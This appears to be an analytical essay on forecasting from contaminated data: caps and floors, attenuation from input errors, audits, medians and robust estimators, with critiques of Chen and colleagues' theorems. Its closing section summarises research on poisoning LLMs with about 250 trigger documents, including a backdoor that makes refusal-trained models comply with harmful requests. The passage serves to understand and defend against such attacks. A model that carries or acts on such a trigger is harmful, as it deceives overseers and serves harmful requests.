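
The calculations so far assume that every forecast is too high by the same amount. The table compares this with two other patterns. In all three, forecasts are 5 units too high on average, and the cap is the same for every product.

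| Excess in the forecast | Loss without a cap | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units for every product | 25.0 | 95 | 23.3 |
| 10% of the correct forecast | 33.3 | 91.7 | 23.1 |
| 10 units at zero sales, falling steadily to none at 100 | 33.3 | None helps | 33.3 |

If the excess is proportional to sales, the largest errors are in the highest forecasts, which are the ones a cap lowers. The best cap removes almost a third of the loss, and any cap between 82.5 and 110 reduces it. If the errors mostly affect slow sellers, the forecasts for the best sellers are nearly right and a single cap doesn't help. Thurow found a negative correlation between workers' reporting errors and their true earnings, so errors don't always grow with the true value.

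An analyst deciding whether a cap is worth having therefore needs to know how far off the forecasts are for the products at the top, which she can't work out from the average bias across the chain.

### A floor when the direction is unknown

Sometimes an analyst suspects that the records are wrong but doesn't know whether the forecasts are too high or too low. Theorem 3 extends the guarantee of Proposition 5 to a range:

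cap ≥ highest correct forecast − |δ|

floor ≤ lowest correct forecast + |δ|

Here |δ| is the size of the bias, whatever its direction. A range that meets both conditions never raises the loss for any product, so it can't raise expected loss. In the running example, the cap must be at least 95 and the floor at most 5.

When the bias is upward, a floor that meets this condition never binds. A product with a correct forecast of 0 gets a recommendation of 5, and every other recommendation is higher, so a floor of 5 changes nothing. Chen and colleagues write that a floor is more likely to be beneficial when the upward bias is large, because the condition is then easier to satisfy. But in their proof, the floor contributes exactly zero under an upward bias, so a larger bias only widens the range of harmless floors without making them more useful.

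A floor above the limit does harm. For products with correct values below 5, forecasts are already too high, and a floor of 10 raises them further. This adds 1.7 to expected loss and cancels all the benefit of a cap at 95.

The floor protects against a downward bias. If the forecasts were 5 units too low instead of too high, the cap of 95 would never bind, and the floor of 5 would reduce expected loss to 23.3. The range from 5 to 95 therefore helps equally whether the forecasts are too high or too low, although only one bound binds in each case.

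If there is no bias, the range moves some correct forecasts and raises expected loss from 0 to 0.8. If there is a bias of 5 in either direction, the range lowers expected loss by 1.7. If these are the only two possibilities, the range lowers expected loss overall when the probability of bias is above one third.

### Errors concentrated in a few stores

With plenty of data, a cap's effect depends only on p times b, so it makes no difference whether the recording errors are few and large or many and small. It does matter whether the errors are concentrated in one group of cases, because the algorithm may learn each group's errors separately.

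Suppose the double counting affects every record in one tenth of the stores and none in the rest. The chain has the same number of bad records as before. If it fits a separate formula for each store, forecasts are 50 units too high in the affected stores and correct elsewhere. The average loss is 250 (one tenth of 50²) instead of 25.

A single formula for all stores, with no input that identifies the store, would spread the excess evenly, so every forecast would be 5 units too high and the loss would again be 25. Separate formulas keep the excess out of the clean stores' forecasts but leave very large errors in the others.

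The next table assumes that the correct forecasts for each store's products are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that the analyst caps only the affected stores. All losses are averages over the whole chain.

| Share of stores affected | Bias in those stores | Loss without a cap | Best cap in those stores | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 25 | 95 | 23.3 |
| One half | 10 | 50 | 90 | 43.3 |
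| One fifth | 25 | 125 | 75 | 83.3 |
| One tenth | 50 | 250 | 50 | 83.3 |

Concentrating the errors in a tenth of the stores multiplies the loss by 10, but it multiplies the benefit of the best cap by 100, from 1.7 to 167. The cap of 50 in the last row binds on every product, so the forecast is always 50, which is still far better than a forecast that is 50 units too high. Any cap from about 10 to 150 lowers expected loss in those stores, so the analyst has a lot of room for error.

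She can help even if she doesn't know which stores are affected. If she knows only that no product sells more than 100 units a week, she can cap every forecast at 100. The cap doesn't change any correct forecast, and it reduces the chain's loss from 250 to 167. When the errors were spread across all stores, the same cap lowered the loss by only 0.8.

The best single cap for the whole chain is about 84, with a loss of 140. It is lower than 100 because the gain in the affected stores outweighs the damage to good forecasts elsewhere. Knowing which stores are affected makes it possible to cap only those, which reduces the loss by another 57, to 83.

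An affected store's sales records may not reveal the fault, because every record is 50 units too high and none stands out. Even a robust estimator such as the median would be too high by the same amount. Comparing the records with deliveries would help, since a store can't keep selling 110 units a week if it receives only 60.

### How much data it takes for bias to dominate

Chen and colleagues derive their results on contamination for an unlimited number of records. With limited data, the forecast also has variance, and the bias may not be the main problem. For a forecast that averages n records of one product, δ² is larger than the variance when

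n > σ²/δ² + (1 − p)/p

Here σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise, which is 100 in the running example. The other term, (1 − p)/p, comes from the recording errors and is the number of correct records for each wrong one.

| Share and size of errors | δ² | Variance per record | Records at which bias² equals variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of records, 500 units | 25 | 2,575 | 103 |
| 10% of records, 50 units | 25 | 325 | 13 |
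| 50% of records, 10 units | 25 | 125 | 5 |
| 40% of records, 50 units | 400 | 700 | 1.75 |

The lasting bias is the same in the first three rows, but a few large errors make the forecast much less stable than many small ones do. With 50 records per product, the variance in the first row is 51.5, about twice the squared bias, so more data would still help a good deal. In the third row the variance is only 2.5, and nearly all of the remaining loss is bias.

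A regression that pools many products reaches this point sooner, because all the records help estimate the same few coefficients. The squared bias equals the average variance at about 65 records in total if the regression has five coefficients, including the intercept, and the errors are those of the running example. A chain with hundreds of products collects that many records in its first week.

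Limited data also weaken the guarantee of Proposition 5. Suppose a product has a correct forecast of 100 and a history of 100 records, of which only two happen to be wrong. If the ordinary noise averages out, the algorithm's forecast is 101, and a cap of 95 increases the error from 1 unit to 5. But averaged over all the batches of records the chain might have collected, the cap lowers the product's expected loss from 28.25 to 25 because it removes the variance.

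Some statistical methods clip their predictions to deal with variance. *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression* (2021) analyses a version of least squares that truncates predictions, because ordinary least squares can be unstable when the inputs are unusual. *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) describes a method with two limits, one based on the range of outcomes in the training records and the other on the range of the fitted model's predictions for the training inputs. Together, the limits helped eliminate extreme predictions in empirical tests.

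Limits taken from the contaminated records can't correct the bias in the running example. The recorded sales of the best-selling products reach 150 or more in the double-counted weeks, and the fitted forecasts range from 5 to 105, so a cap at either maximum would never change a forecast. Only a cap below 105 can correct any of the bias, and the analyst has to get it from a source other than these records.

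## When the inputs are wrong

Errors in the inputs can distort the fitted formula even if they average to zero, unlike errors in recorded sales, which bias the forecasts only if they don't average out. A visitor counter that reads too high as often as too low still distorts the formula, however many records the chain collects.

Suppose the chain forecasts a store's weekly sales from a counter at the door. The store gets between 0 and 1,000 visitors a week, with an average of 500, and sells one unit for every ten visitors, so correct forecasts range from 0 to 100. The counter misses some people in a crowd and counts some staff as customers. Its errors average zero and are unrelated to the true number of visitors.

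If we count visitors in hundreds, the true slope is 10 units per hundred visitors. The true number of visitors has a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 200 people), and the counting error has a variance of 1 (a standard deviation of 100 people).

### Why the fitted slope is too flat

With one input, least squares divides the covariance between the recorded input and the outcome by the variance of the recorded input. Random counting errors leave the covariance unchanged, because they are unrelated to sales, but they add to the variance:

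fitted slope = 10 × 4 / (4 + 1) = 8

*Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) gives the classical attenuation factor for linear models as the variance of the true input divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Here the factor is 0.8.

The flattening occurs because an unusually high count is partly a counting error. Among weeks with a recorded count of 800, more are overcounts of ordinary weeks than undercounts of very busy ones, since very busy weeks are rarer. On average about 740 people came, and the store sold about 74 units instead of 80. Very low counts are too low for the same reason. The fitted line still passes through the average week, so its intercept rises from 0 to 10:

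forecast = 10 + 8 × recorded visitors, in hundreds

*Counterfactual Uncertainty Quantification of Factual Estimand of Efficacy* (2024), a paper on clinical trials, attributes the effect to a correlation. Here, the recorded count and the part of sales that the regression leaves unexplained both contain the counting error, so they are correlated. Least squares assumes that they are uncorrelated, and violating that assumption pulls the coefficient towards zero.

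Chen and colleagues' Lemma 3 covers any number of inputs. Write β for the true coefficients, Σ₁ for the matrix of average products of the true inputs, and Σ₂ for the same matrix for their errors. As records accumulate, the fitted coefficients approach

β − (Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹Σ₂β

For the visitor count, measured from its average, this is 10 − (1/5) × 10 = 8. The proof assumes that the errors average zero, but the lemma doesn't state this assumption. A constant excess in the counts would only shift the intercept.

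An error in one input can distort the coefficients of the others. Suppose the chain also counts cars in the car park. This count is exact, also has a variance of 4, and has a correlation of 0.5 with the true number of visitors, but the number of cars doesn't help predict sales once we know how many people came. The fitted slope for visitors then falls to 7.5, and cars get a slope of 1.25 instead of zero, because the car count acts as a second, indirect measure of visitors. An analyst who reads the coefficients as causes would wrongly conclude that having more cars in the car park increases sales even when the number of visitors stays the same.

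The flattening depends on the variance of the errors, so a few large miscounts cause more of it than many small ones. In the next table, the counter overcounts with probability p and undercounts with probability p, always by the same number of visitors.

| Chance of a miscount in each direction | Size of a miscount | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 visitors | 8.2 |
| 10% | 300 visitors | 6.9 |
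| 2% | 1,500 visitors | 3.1 |

Chance times size is the same in every row. (A real counter can't show fewer than zero visitors, so undercounts of 1,500 serve only to keep the arithmetic symmetrical.)

### Errors in training, in today's count, or in both

The algorithm uses past visitor counts to fit the slope and today's count to make the forecast. Either input can be wrong while the other is right.

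If only the training counts are wrong, the slope is 8 instead of 10. The forecast is then off by 2 units for every hundred visitors above or below the average, so the expected loss is 2² × 4 = 16. If only today's count is wrong, the counting error is multiplied by the correct slope of 10, and the expected loss is 10² × 1 = 100. If both are wrong, the slope error adds 2² × 4 and the counting error adds 8² × 1, for an expected loss of 80.

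| | Flattened slope (8) | True slope (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's count is correct | 16 | 0 |
| Today's count has the usual error | 80 | 100 |

The bottom row shows how a well-informed analyst could increase the expected loss by correcting the slope. The standard correction, which *An Approximate Quasi-Likelihood Approach for Error-Prone Failure Time Outcomes and Exposures* (2020) sets out, divides the fitted slope by the attenuation factor, which here gives 8/0.8 = 10, the true slope. But if today's count comes from the same faulty counter, this correction raises the expected loss from 80 to 100. A count of 800 from that counter usually means about 740 visitors. The fitted slope already accounts for this difference, so correcting it amounts to treating 800 as the true number of visitors.

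The analyst can avoid the harm by adjusting the count as well. If she replaces 800 with 740 and applies the true slope, she forecasts 74, the same as the uncorrected formula gives. *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) proposes a similar "pseudo-correction" for treatment decisions about new patients, using the adjustment learned when fitting the model.

The correction also makes the slope less certain. Suppose the fitted slope of 8 has a standard error of 0.5 and an audit of the counter puts the attenuation factor at 0.8 with a standard error of 0.05. The variance formula in *An Approximate Quasi-Likelihood Approach for Error-Prone Failure Time Outcomes and Exposures* gives the corrected slope a standard error of about 0.88, with half of the variance coming from the audit.

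Statisticians have disagreed about whether to correct a model for noise in its inputs when future inputs will be just as noisy. *MEBoost* (2017), which introduces a method for choosing among many error-prone inputs, reports that Buonaccorsi argued against correcting because future predictions will use the noisy inputs. In *MEBoost*'s simulations, however, correcting reduced prediction error whether the predictions used true or noisy inputs. With unlimited data, ordinary least squares on the noisy inputs gives the best linear prediction from them, so the gain probably comes from limited data and from the choice of inputs. The result is therefore weak support for steepening a single slope fitted to thousands of records.

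The case for correcting is much stronger when the new inputs are better than the old ones. *Measurement error and precision medicine* describes studies that use error-prone measurements to save money, although doctors may later have the true values. In the retail example, if the chain installs a new counter that makes no errors, correcting the slope lowers the loss from 16 to 0. If the new counter still makes errors, the chain should switch from the slope of 8 to 10 only if the standard deviation of those errors is below about 67 visitors, compared with 100 for the old counter.

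### Why a cap doesn't help a flattened forecast

When only the training counts are wrong, the forecasts are too close to the middle.

| Visitors | Correct forecast | Forecast with slope 8 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| 200 | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 800 | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90 | −10 |

The forecasts run only from 10 to 90, so a cap of 100 and a floor of 0 never change them. A cap low enough to change any forecast makes the forecasts less accurate, because it lowers the highest ones, which are already too low. With a cap of 80, the forecast for the busiest week falls from 90 to 80, and its loss rises from 100 to 400.

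Chen and colleagues say that bias from wrong inputs can be translated into bias in the outcomes, and that the conditions of Theorem 3, their guarantee for a cap and a floor, then apply similarly. But Theorem 3 assumes that every forecast is off by the same amount. Here the error ranges from +10 to −10, so it isn't obvious which number to use.

The average error is zero, which gives a cap of 100 and a floor of 0. The largest error is 10, which gives a cap of 90 and a floor of 10. The formula can only produce forecasts from 10 to 90, so neither pair of bounds changes any forecast.

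The largest error can also give harmful bounds. Suppose visitor numbers average 300 instead of 500, with the same range and attenuation factor. Forecasts then run from 6 to 86, and the largest error is 14, in the busiest weeks. A floor of 14 would satisfy the condition, but it would raise the forecast for a week without visitors from 6 to 14, when the correct forecast is 0, and the loss would rise from 36 to 196. The remark therefore doesn't hold for flattened slopes in general.

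It does hold if the wrong inputs shift every forecast equally. If the counter always added 50 visitors during training and a technician has since repaired it, every forecast is 5 units too low, and a floor of 5 helps just as it does when the sales records are too low.

For a flattened slope, a useful bound has to push forecasts outwards and depend on the input. The analyst could require a forecast of at least 90 in any week with 900 or more visitors. The correct forecast in those weeks is never below 90, so this floor can't do harm, and it raises the forecast for a week with 900 visitors from 82 to the correct 90. But the analyst needs a reliable visitor count for that week.

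### Bounds when today's input is wrong

Theorem 4 concerns an algorithm that has learned the correct coefficients but receives a wrong input on the day. The resulting forecast is at least b units too high with probability p or more, and at least b units too low with probability p or more. The theorem says that a range does not raise expected loss if

cap ≥ highest correct forecast − b√(p/(1 − p))

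floor ≤ lowest correct forecast + b√(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the chance of an error in one direction, so the total share of wrong inputs is at least 2p, and p must be below 0.5. The preprint's wording can be read as limiting b to less than 0.5 as well, but the proof holds without that limit.

The square root comes from balancing gains and losses in the busiest week, when the correct forecast is 100. If the count makes the forecast 30 units too high in 10% of cases and 30 units too low in another 10%, the formula allows a cap of 90.

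| Error in the forecast | Chance | Forecast | Forecast with a cap of 90 | Loss without cap | Loss with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | 10% | 130 | 90 | 900 | 100 |
| None | 80% | 100 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| −30 | 10% | 70 | 70 | 900 | 900 |

The cap lowers the loss by 800 in a tenth of cases and raises it by 100 in eight tenths, so it breaks even. If r is the distance from the cap up to the correct forecast, the cap breaks even when pb² = (1 − p)r², and solving for r gives the formula.

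This guarantee is weaker than the one for contaminated sales records, which holds for every product. Here the cap makes eight forecasts worse for every one it improves, and its gains match its losses only because the one improvement is so large. A manager who reviewed a few weeks of such overrides could easily see only harm.

The cap does better in less busy weeks because it removes large overestimates without changing correct forecasts. The next table shows the effect when both bounds are at the limit and correct forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100, which raises the variance of visitor numbers from 4 to about 8.3. The table uses the same three miscounts as before, and each hundred visitors still changes the forecast by 10 units.

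| Chance of error in each direction (p) | Size of error (b) | How far bounds may cut into the range | Expected loss without bounds | Expected loss with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 7.5 | 90 | 76.5 |
| 10% | 30 | 10 | 180 | 132 |
| 2% | 150 | 21.4 | 900 | 129 |

In every row, p times b is 3. If the errors were in the sales records, training would average them, and that product alone would determine how low a cap could safely go. An error in today's count goes straight into one forecast, and once squared, an error of 150 is a hundred times as large as an error of 15. Bounds therefore have more to correct when the errors are few and large, and can safely be tighter.

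Cutting as far as the limit allows isn't always best. In the first two rows, the best bounds are at the limit. In the last row, a range from 12.5 to 87.5 does better than the limit and reduces the loss to 102.

If the counter errs only by overcounting, for instance by including staff, the same balancing allows the cap to be b√p below the highest correct forecast. That is 9.5 units when p is 10% and b is 30, almost the same as before. The floor can no longer cut into the range.

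### A conflict in the theorem's assumptions

As the preprint states it, Theorem 4 applies to no data at all, because two of its assumptions contradict each other.

Chen and colleagues use least squares to fit the coefficients to records with wrong inputs. Lemma 3 shows that the fitted coefficients approach the true coefficients β if and only if Σ₂β = 0. They assume this condition in Assumption 5, which also requires the input errors to raise the forecast by at least b with probability at least p, and to lower it by at least b with probability at least p.

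An input error U changes the forecast by Uᵀβ, the sum of each input's error times its coefficient. The average square of this change is βᵀΣ₂β. If Σ₂β = 0, the average square is zero, so the change is zero in practically every case. But if the forecast is off by at least b with a total probability of at least 2p, the average square is at least 2pb². With the numbers above, that is at least 180, so the two conditions cannot both hold.

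Inputs can contain errors and still satisfy Σ₂β = 0. Suppose a store has a counter at each of its two entrances, and the system sometimes credits a visitor to the wrong door. Each count is wrong, but their total is right, and a formula that gives both counts the same slope uses only the total. The slopes and the forecast therefore stay correct, so there is no error for a bound to fix. In the running example, which has a single counter, Σ₂β is 1 × 10, so the condition fails.

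To repair the proof, we can drop Σ₂β = 0 and assume instead that the algorithm learned its coefficients from clean inputs. This could be true if the chain checked its past counts against video before training but takes today's count straight from the sensor. The rest of the proof still holds without changes, because it uses only the correct coefficients, the independence of today's error from the true inputs, and the minimum chance of large errors in each direction. The tables above use the repaired version. Anyone citing Theorem 4 should check whether Chen and colleagues have changed the assumption in a later version of the paper.

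The repaired theorem covers fewer cases, and it does not cover the common one in which the same faulty counter supplied both the training data and today's input. Suppose the true visitor numbers and the counting errors both follow bell curves, with the variances of 4 and 1 used earlier. The table compares forecasts without bounds and with a range from 10 to 90.

| Slope | Expected loss without bounds | Expected loss with a range of 10 to 90 |
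|---|---|---|
| 8 (fitted to the faulty counts) | 80 | 81.8 |
| 10 (fitted to clean counts, or corrected) | 100 | 95.8 |

The bounds help the steeper slope because it overreacts to high and low counts. They hurt the flatter one because, when the distributions are bell curves, its forecast is already the average of the correct forecasts for weeks with that recorded count. Any fixed cap or floor that takes effect moves the forecast away from that average. An analyst who first corrected the slope and then added the bounds would find that the bounds reduced her loss, but it would still be higher than if she had left the algorithm alone.

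Rare, large errors change this comparison. If 4% of counts are off by 1,500 visitors and correct forecasts are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, a line fitted to the faulty counts has an expected loss of 433, because it flattens the forecasts for the 96% of weeks when the count was right. A clean slope with a range from 12.5 to 87.5 has a loss of 102.

A fixed bound also can't distinguish a busy week from a miscount. An analyst who knows that the counter failed on Saturday can correct that week's forecast and leave the others alone. There is some evidence that people can tell which outputs to correct. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff at a child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong.

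## Repairing the data or the model first

A cap or floor leaves the bad records in place and only limits their effect on the forecast. One objection is that the chain should deal with the records instead. If it can measure the recording error, it can subtract that error from the data. Otherwise, it may be able to use a fitting method that bad records hardly affect. Chen and colleagues compare human bounds only with ordinary least squares, so their results don't show whether a bound is the best remedy. In the running example, both alternatives do far better than any single cap.

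### Auditing a sample of records

Suppose an auditor draws 400 sales records at random and compares each one with that week's receipts. Each difference is the recording error alone, because the ordinary noise in that week's sales affects the record and the receipts equally. The differences have a variance of 225, or a standard deviation of 15, so their average estimates the bias of 5 with a standard error of 15/√400 = 0.75.

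The chain then subtracts the estimate from every forecast. If it has plenty of records, the only remaining error is the error in the audit's estimate, so expected loss falls from 25 to 0.75², or about 0.56. With the best cap, expected loss is still 23.3.

The benefit comes from the subtraction, not from correcting the wrong records the auditor finds. If the chain has 100,000 records, 10,000 are wrong, and correcting the 40 or so in the sample lowers the bias only from 5 to 4.98.

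An audit of ten records is enough to do slightly better than the best cap, because subtracting an error estimated from k records leaves an expected loss of 225/k. In general, the correction breaks even at (1 − p)/p records. That is 9 records in the running example, 1 if half the records are off by 10 units, and 99 if one record in a hundred is off by 500. Rare errors need a larger audit because a small sample may contain none of them. If 1% of records are faulty, a sample of 100 will contain no faulty records more than a third of the time.

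The sample has to be random. For a product with a correct forecast of 60, nearly every record above 100 is double-counted, so an auditor who checked only those records would estimate a bias of 50. Subtracting 50 would leave the forecast 45 units too low, with a loss of 2,025.

An average for the whole chain can also hide large differences between stores. Suppose again that every record is wrong in a tenth of the stores, and the chain fits a separate formula for each store. Subtracting 5 from every forecast then lowers the loss only from 250 to 225. If the auditor instead checks ten records in each of 40 stores, the affected stores are easy to identify, and the chain can subtract 50 from only their forecasts. That removes the whole error, while the best cap in those stores leaves a loss of 83.

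The chain could also refit its formula using only the 400 corrected records. With five coefficients, the expected loss would be about 1.25 (5 × 100/400). That is worse than 0.56, but refitting doesn't require the recording errors to be independent of the inputs. It would also work if the till double-counted only during promotions, or if the errors grew with sales.

### When an audit is impossible or too late

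An audit needs a second source that doesn't share the fault. If the receipts come from the same till and repeat the double counting, the auditor will find no differences and wrongly conclude there is no bias. For stock-outs, there may be no second source, because nobody recorded how many customers would have bought the product after it sold out.

The analyst may also have no access to the records. A petrol station manager who uses a vendor's pricing software sees the recommended price but may not see the data behind it.

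An audit may also take too long. If it takes two weeks and the next forecast takes effect tonight, the chain has to manage without an estimate until the audit ends, but an analyst can set a cap immediately.

A correction can also become outdated. Suppose a technician repairs the till, and clean records gradually replace the bad ones in the training data. Subtracting 5 helps only while the true bias is above 2.5. Once the bias is gone, the correction makes every forecast 5 units too low, and the loss is 25 again. A cap of 95 left in place would add only 0.4 to the expected loss of unbiased forecasts.

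### Using the median instead of the mean

Without an audit, the chain can still change how it calculates its forecasts. For a single product, the simplest robust method is to forecast the median of past records instead of the mean.

Suppose the correct forecast for a product is 60. Nine tenths of its records scatter around 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and one tenth scatter around 110. Nearly all the wrong records lie above the median, so about five ninths of the correct records must lie below it. With bell-shaped noise, the median is 61.4, while the mean is 65. The median would still be 61.4 if the wrong records were 5,000 units too high, because it depends on how many records lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are.

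If half the records are 10 units too high, the median is no better than the mean. The correct records scatter around 60 and the wrong ones around 70, so both the median and the mean are 65. No method could find the right answer from these records alone, because they would look the same if the correct forecast were 70 and half the records were 10 units too low. An analyst who knows that the till never undercounts can rule out 70.

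The table compares an audit of 400 records with the median when data is plentiful. In every row the mean is 5 units too high, so the loss is 25 without a correction and 23.3 with the best cap.

| Share and size of errors | Error of the median | Loss with the median | Loss after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of records, 500 units | 0.1 | 0.02 | 6.2 |
| 10% of records, 50 units | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
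| 20% of records, 25 units | 3.1 | 9.6 | 0.25 |
| 50% of records, 10 units | 5.0 | 25 | 0.06 |

The median works best against a few large errors, and the audit against many small ones. Human knowledge is therefore most valuable when moderate errors are widespread and nobody can audit the records. But such errors don't stand out in the data, so the analyst has to learn about the fault, or about normal sales, from another source.

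The median is less accurate than the mean when the records are clean. With 100 records, its expected loss is about 1.6, compared with 1 for the mean. For a formula with several inputs, the equivalent method minimises the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors. In the running example, its intercept would be 1.4 units too high instead of 5.

### Huber's model and the breakdown point

Statisticians usually describe data of this kind with Huber's contamination model:

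distribution of the records = (1 − p) × clean distribution + p × any distribution

The bad records can be of any size and can be too high or too low. Double counting is a special case in which the second distribution is the clean one shifted up by 50 units.

Under this model, the median is furthest off when all the bad records are on the same side. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and there is plenty of data, the median is off by at most 1.4 units when 10% of the records are bad, 3.2 units when 20% are, and 9.7 units when 40% are. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) shows that, in general, the median's error in standard deviations of the noise is roughly proportional to 1/√n + p, where n is the number of records and p is the fraction that are bad. Adding records reduces only the first term. No estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor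 for every kind of contamination the model allows.

*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) defines the breakdown point as the largest share of bad records an estimator can tolerate. Beyond that share, bad records can move the result arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is zero for the mean and one half for the median. If a clerk types 60,000 instead of 60 in one record out of a hundred, the mean jumps from about 60 to 659.

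An estimator can become inaccurate well before it breaks down. If 40% of the records are off by 50 units, the median is 9.7 units too high and has a loss of 94. The mean is much worse, with a loss of 400 without a cap and 293 with the best cap.

Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, first published in 1964, derived the most robust estimators for bell-shaped data with contamination, which lie between the mean and the median. The method now known as Huber loss squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. At a common setting, which in this example treats errors above about 13 units as large, the forecast is 1.8 units too high. The median does slightly better here but loses much more precision when the records are clean.

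### What a robust method needs to know

Chen and colleagues leave robust estimators out of their model. They explain in a footnote that these methods usually require information an algorithm doesn't have in practice, such as whether the data are contaminated or how the contamination arises.

The median doesn't require this information, but some other methods do. Suppose the chain discards the highest tenth of a product's records and averages the rest. The table shows the forecast's error when there is plenty of data and the wrong records are 50 units too high.

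| Share of wrong records | Mean | Mean without the highest tenth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 10% | +5 | 0 | +1.4 |
| 20% | +10 | +4.7 | +3.2 |

Discarding a tenth of the records works almost perfectly when exactly a tenth are wrong and all the errors are upward. It does worse than taking the median when 0% or 20% of the records are wrong.

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, agree that most robust algorithms need a tight upper limit on the share of bad records to come close to their best accuracy, and that such limits are not available in practice. But they give a general technique for converting these algorithms into ones that achieve essentially the same accuracy without being given a limit, which considerably weakens the footnote's argument.

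The argument is stronger when the analyst also needs to know how far off the forecast might be. Luo and Gao point out that the median's margin of error depends on the share of bad records, which the analyst cannot determine from the data under Huber's model. An interval that is valid for any share up to 5% has to be much wider than the usual one, even if every record is correct.

The cost is smaller if the bad records have the same noise as the good ones, as they do in the running example. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, study this case. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 records, all of them correct, and wants an interval half as wide. The rates in the two papers imply the following requirements:

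| What the analyst knows | Records needed to halve the interval |
|---|---|
| No records are wrong | 40,000 |
| Some may be wrong, but with the same noise | 160,000 |
| Some may be wrong in any way | 10,000,000,000,000,000 |

*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) studies the problem for many quantities at once. The difficulty again depends on whether the share of contaminated data is known.

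For the forecast, Wang and colleagues report that not knowing the share of wrong records does not worsen the best achievable rate. If fewer than half of the records are wrong and the noise is the same for all records, the error can even shrink towards zero as records accumulate, while the median's error does not. But it shrinks very slowly. With a tenth of the records wrong, going from 10,000 records to a million reduces the relevant term by only about a quarter.

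An audit can estimate the share of records that are wrong. If 40 of 400 audited records turn out to be wrong, the true share is probably between 7% and 13%, so with plenty of data the median is off by at most about 1.9 units.

Statistical tests can be more sensitive to a wrong guess about the share of bad records. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study tests that decide which of two distributions produced the data. They construct cases in which slightly underestimating that share makes the standard robust test no better than chance, and slightly overestimating it greatly increases the data needed. These are worst cases, so an ordinary sales comparison need not behave this way.

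### Recent guarantees and their assumptions

Research on more complex models has produced guarantees for learning from contaminated data, but most of them limit the damage instead of removing it.

In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) consider yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a product will sell out. An adversary may replace a share p of the training records, inputs and answers alike. The simplest approach is to choose the rule with the fewest mistakes on the contaminated records, but its error rate can reach 2p. If the adversary replaces 10% of the records, the rule may match all the false ones while misclassifying the 10% that were removed and another 10% that remain, for an error rate of 20%.

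The new algorithm lowers the error rate to about p, or 10% in this case. It needs a separate sample of clean inputs, but not their answers, and its predictions are partly random. To run efficiently, it also needs either a fast way to find the best-fitting rule or restrictions on the rules and the inputs.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) look for decisions that hold up when future conditions differ from the past and some of the training data are wrong. Their bound on the method's error is proportional to √p, where p is the share of bad records, so reducing that share from 10% to 1% cuts the bound to about a third. They assume that p is below half and that the clean data have limited variance, and one step of the algorithm takes p as an input. The guarantee doesn't cover squared error, because it requires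 a loss that grows at most linearly with the prediction error.

Linear regression has a guarantee that looks much stronger, but it can't hold for the intercept in general. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) cites a result that fitting with Huber loss can approach the true coefficients even when nearly all the records are contaminated. But when half of the records are 10 units off, no one can tell from the data whether the correct forecast is 60 or 70. In the running example, the intercept is the only coefficient that is wrong.

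*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) addresses contamination that appears after training, when a small share of future cases may be unlike anything in the data. If outcomes have no upper limit, the worst-case loss can be infinite, and no decision looks better than any other. The method finds a region that contains most of the data, gives the worst case inside it a fixed weight that someone has to choose, and separately limits the effect of cases outside it. It performed competitively in experiments that included stock control with occasional extreme demand, but it doesn't correct errors in past records.

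### When the number of bad records matters more than their share

In the running example, a fixed number of bad records does less harm as the data grow. If 250 records are 50 units too high, the bias is 1.25 units with 10,000 records in total and almost zero with ten million. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word or word fragment in text, can behave very differently.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They added 100, 250 or 500 false documents to the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise.

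The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

In two other kinds of experiment, the number of false documents also mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, researchers put false examples in the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the model then complied with such requests when the trigger was present. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching attack.

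The trigger may explain why clean text didn't dilute the effect. A linear formula can behave the same way. Suppose the 250 false sales records all carry a discount code that appears nowhere else, and the formula includes a term for that code. Least squares will then add about 50 units to any forecast with the code, whether the chain has ten thousand other records or ten million, because the other records contain no information about the code's effect. Forecasts without the code are unaffected.

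The average bias is a poor guide to this kind of fault, and a random audit is unlikely to find it. If the documents in the 13-billion-parameter experiment were of similar length, a sample of 400 would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a false one. An analyst who reviewed ordinary outputs wouldn't notice the fault either, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. In the sales example, a cap would still limit the damage, even if nobody knew that the code existed. If the code raised a forecast from 80 to 130, a cap of 100 would remove 30 of the 50 extra units.

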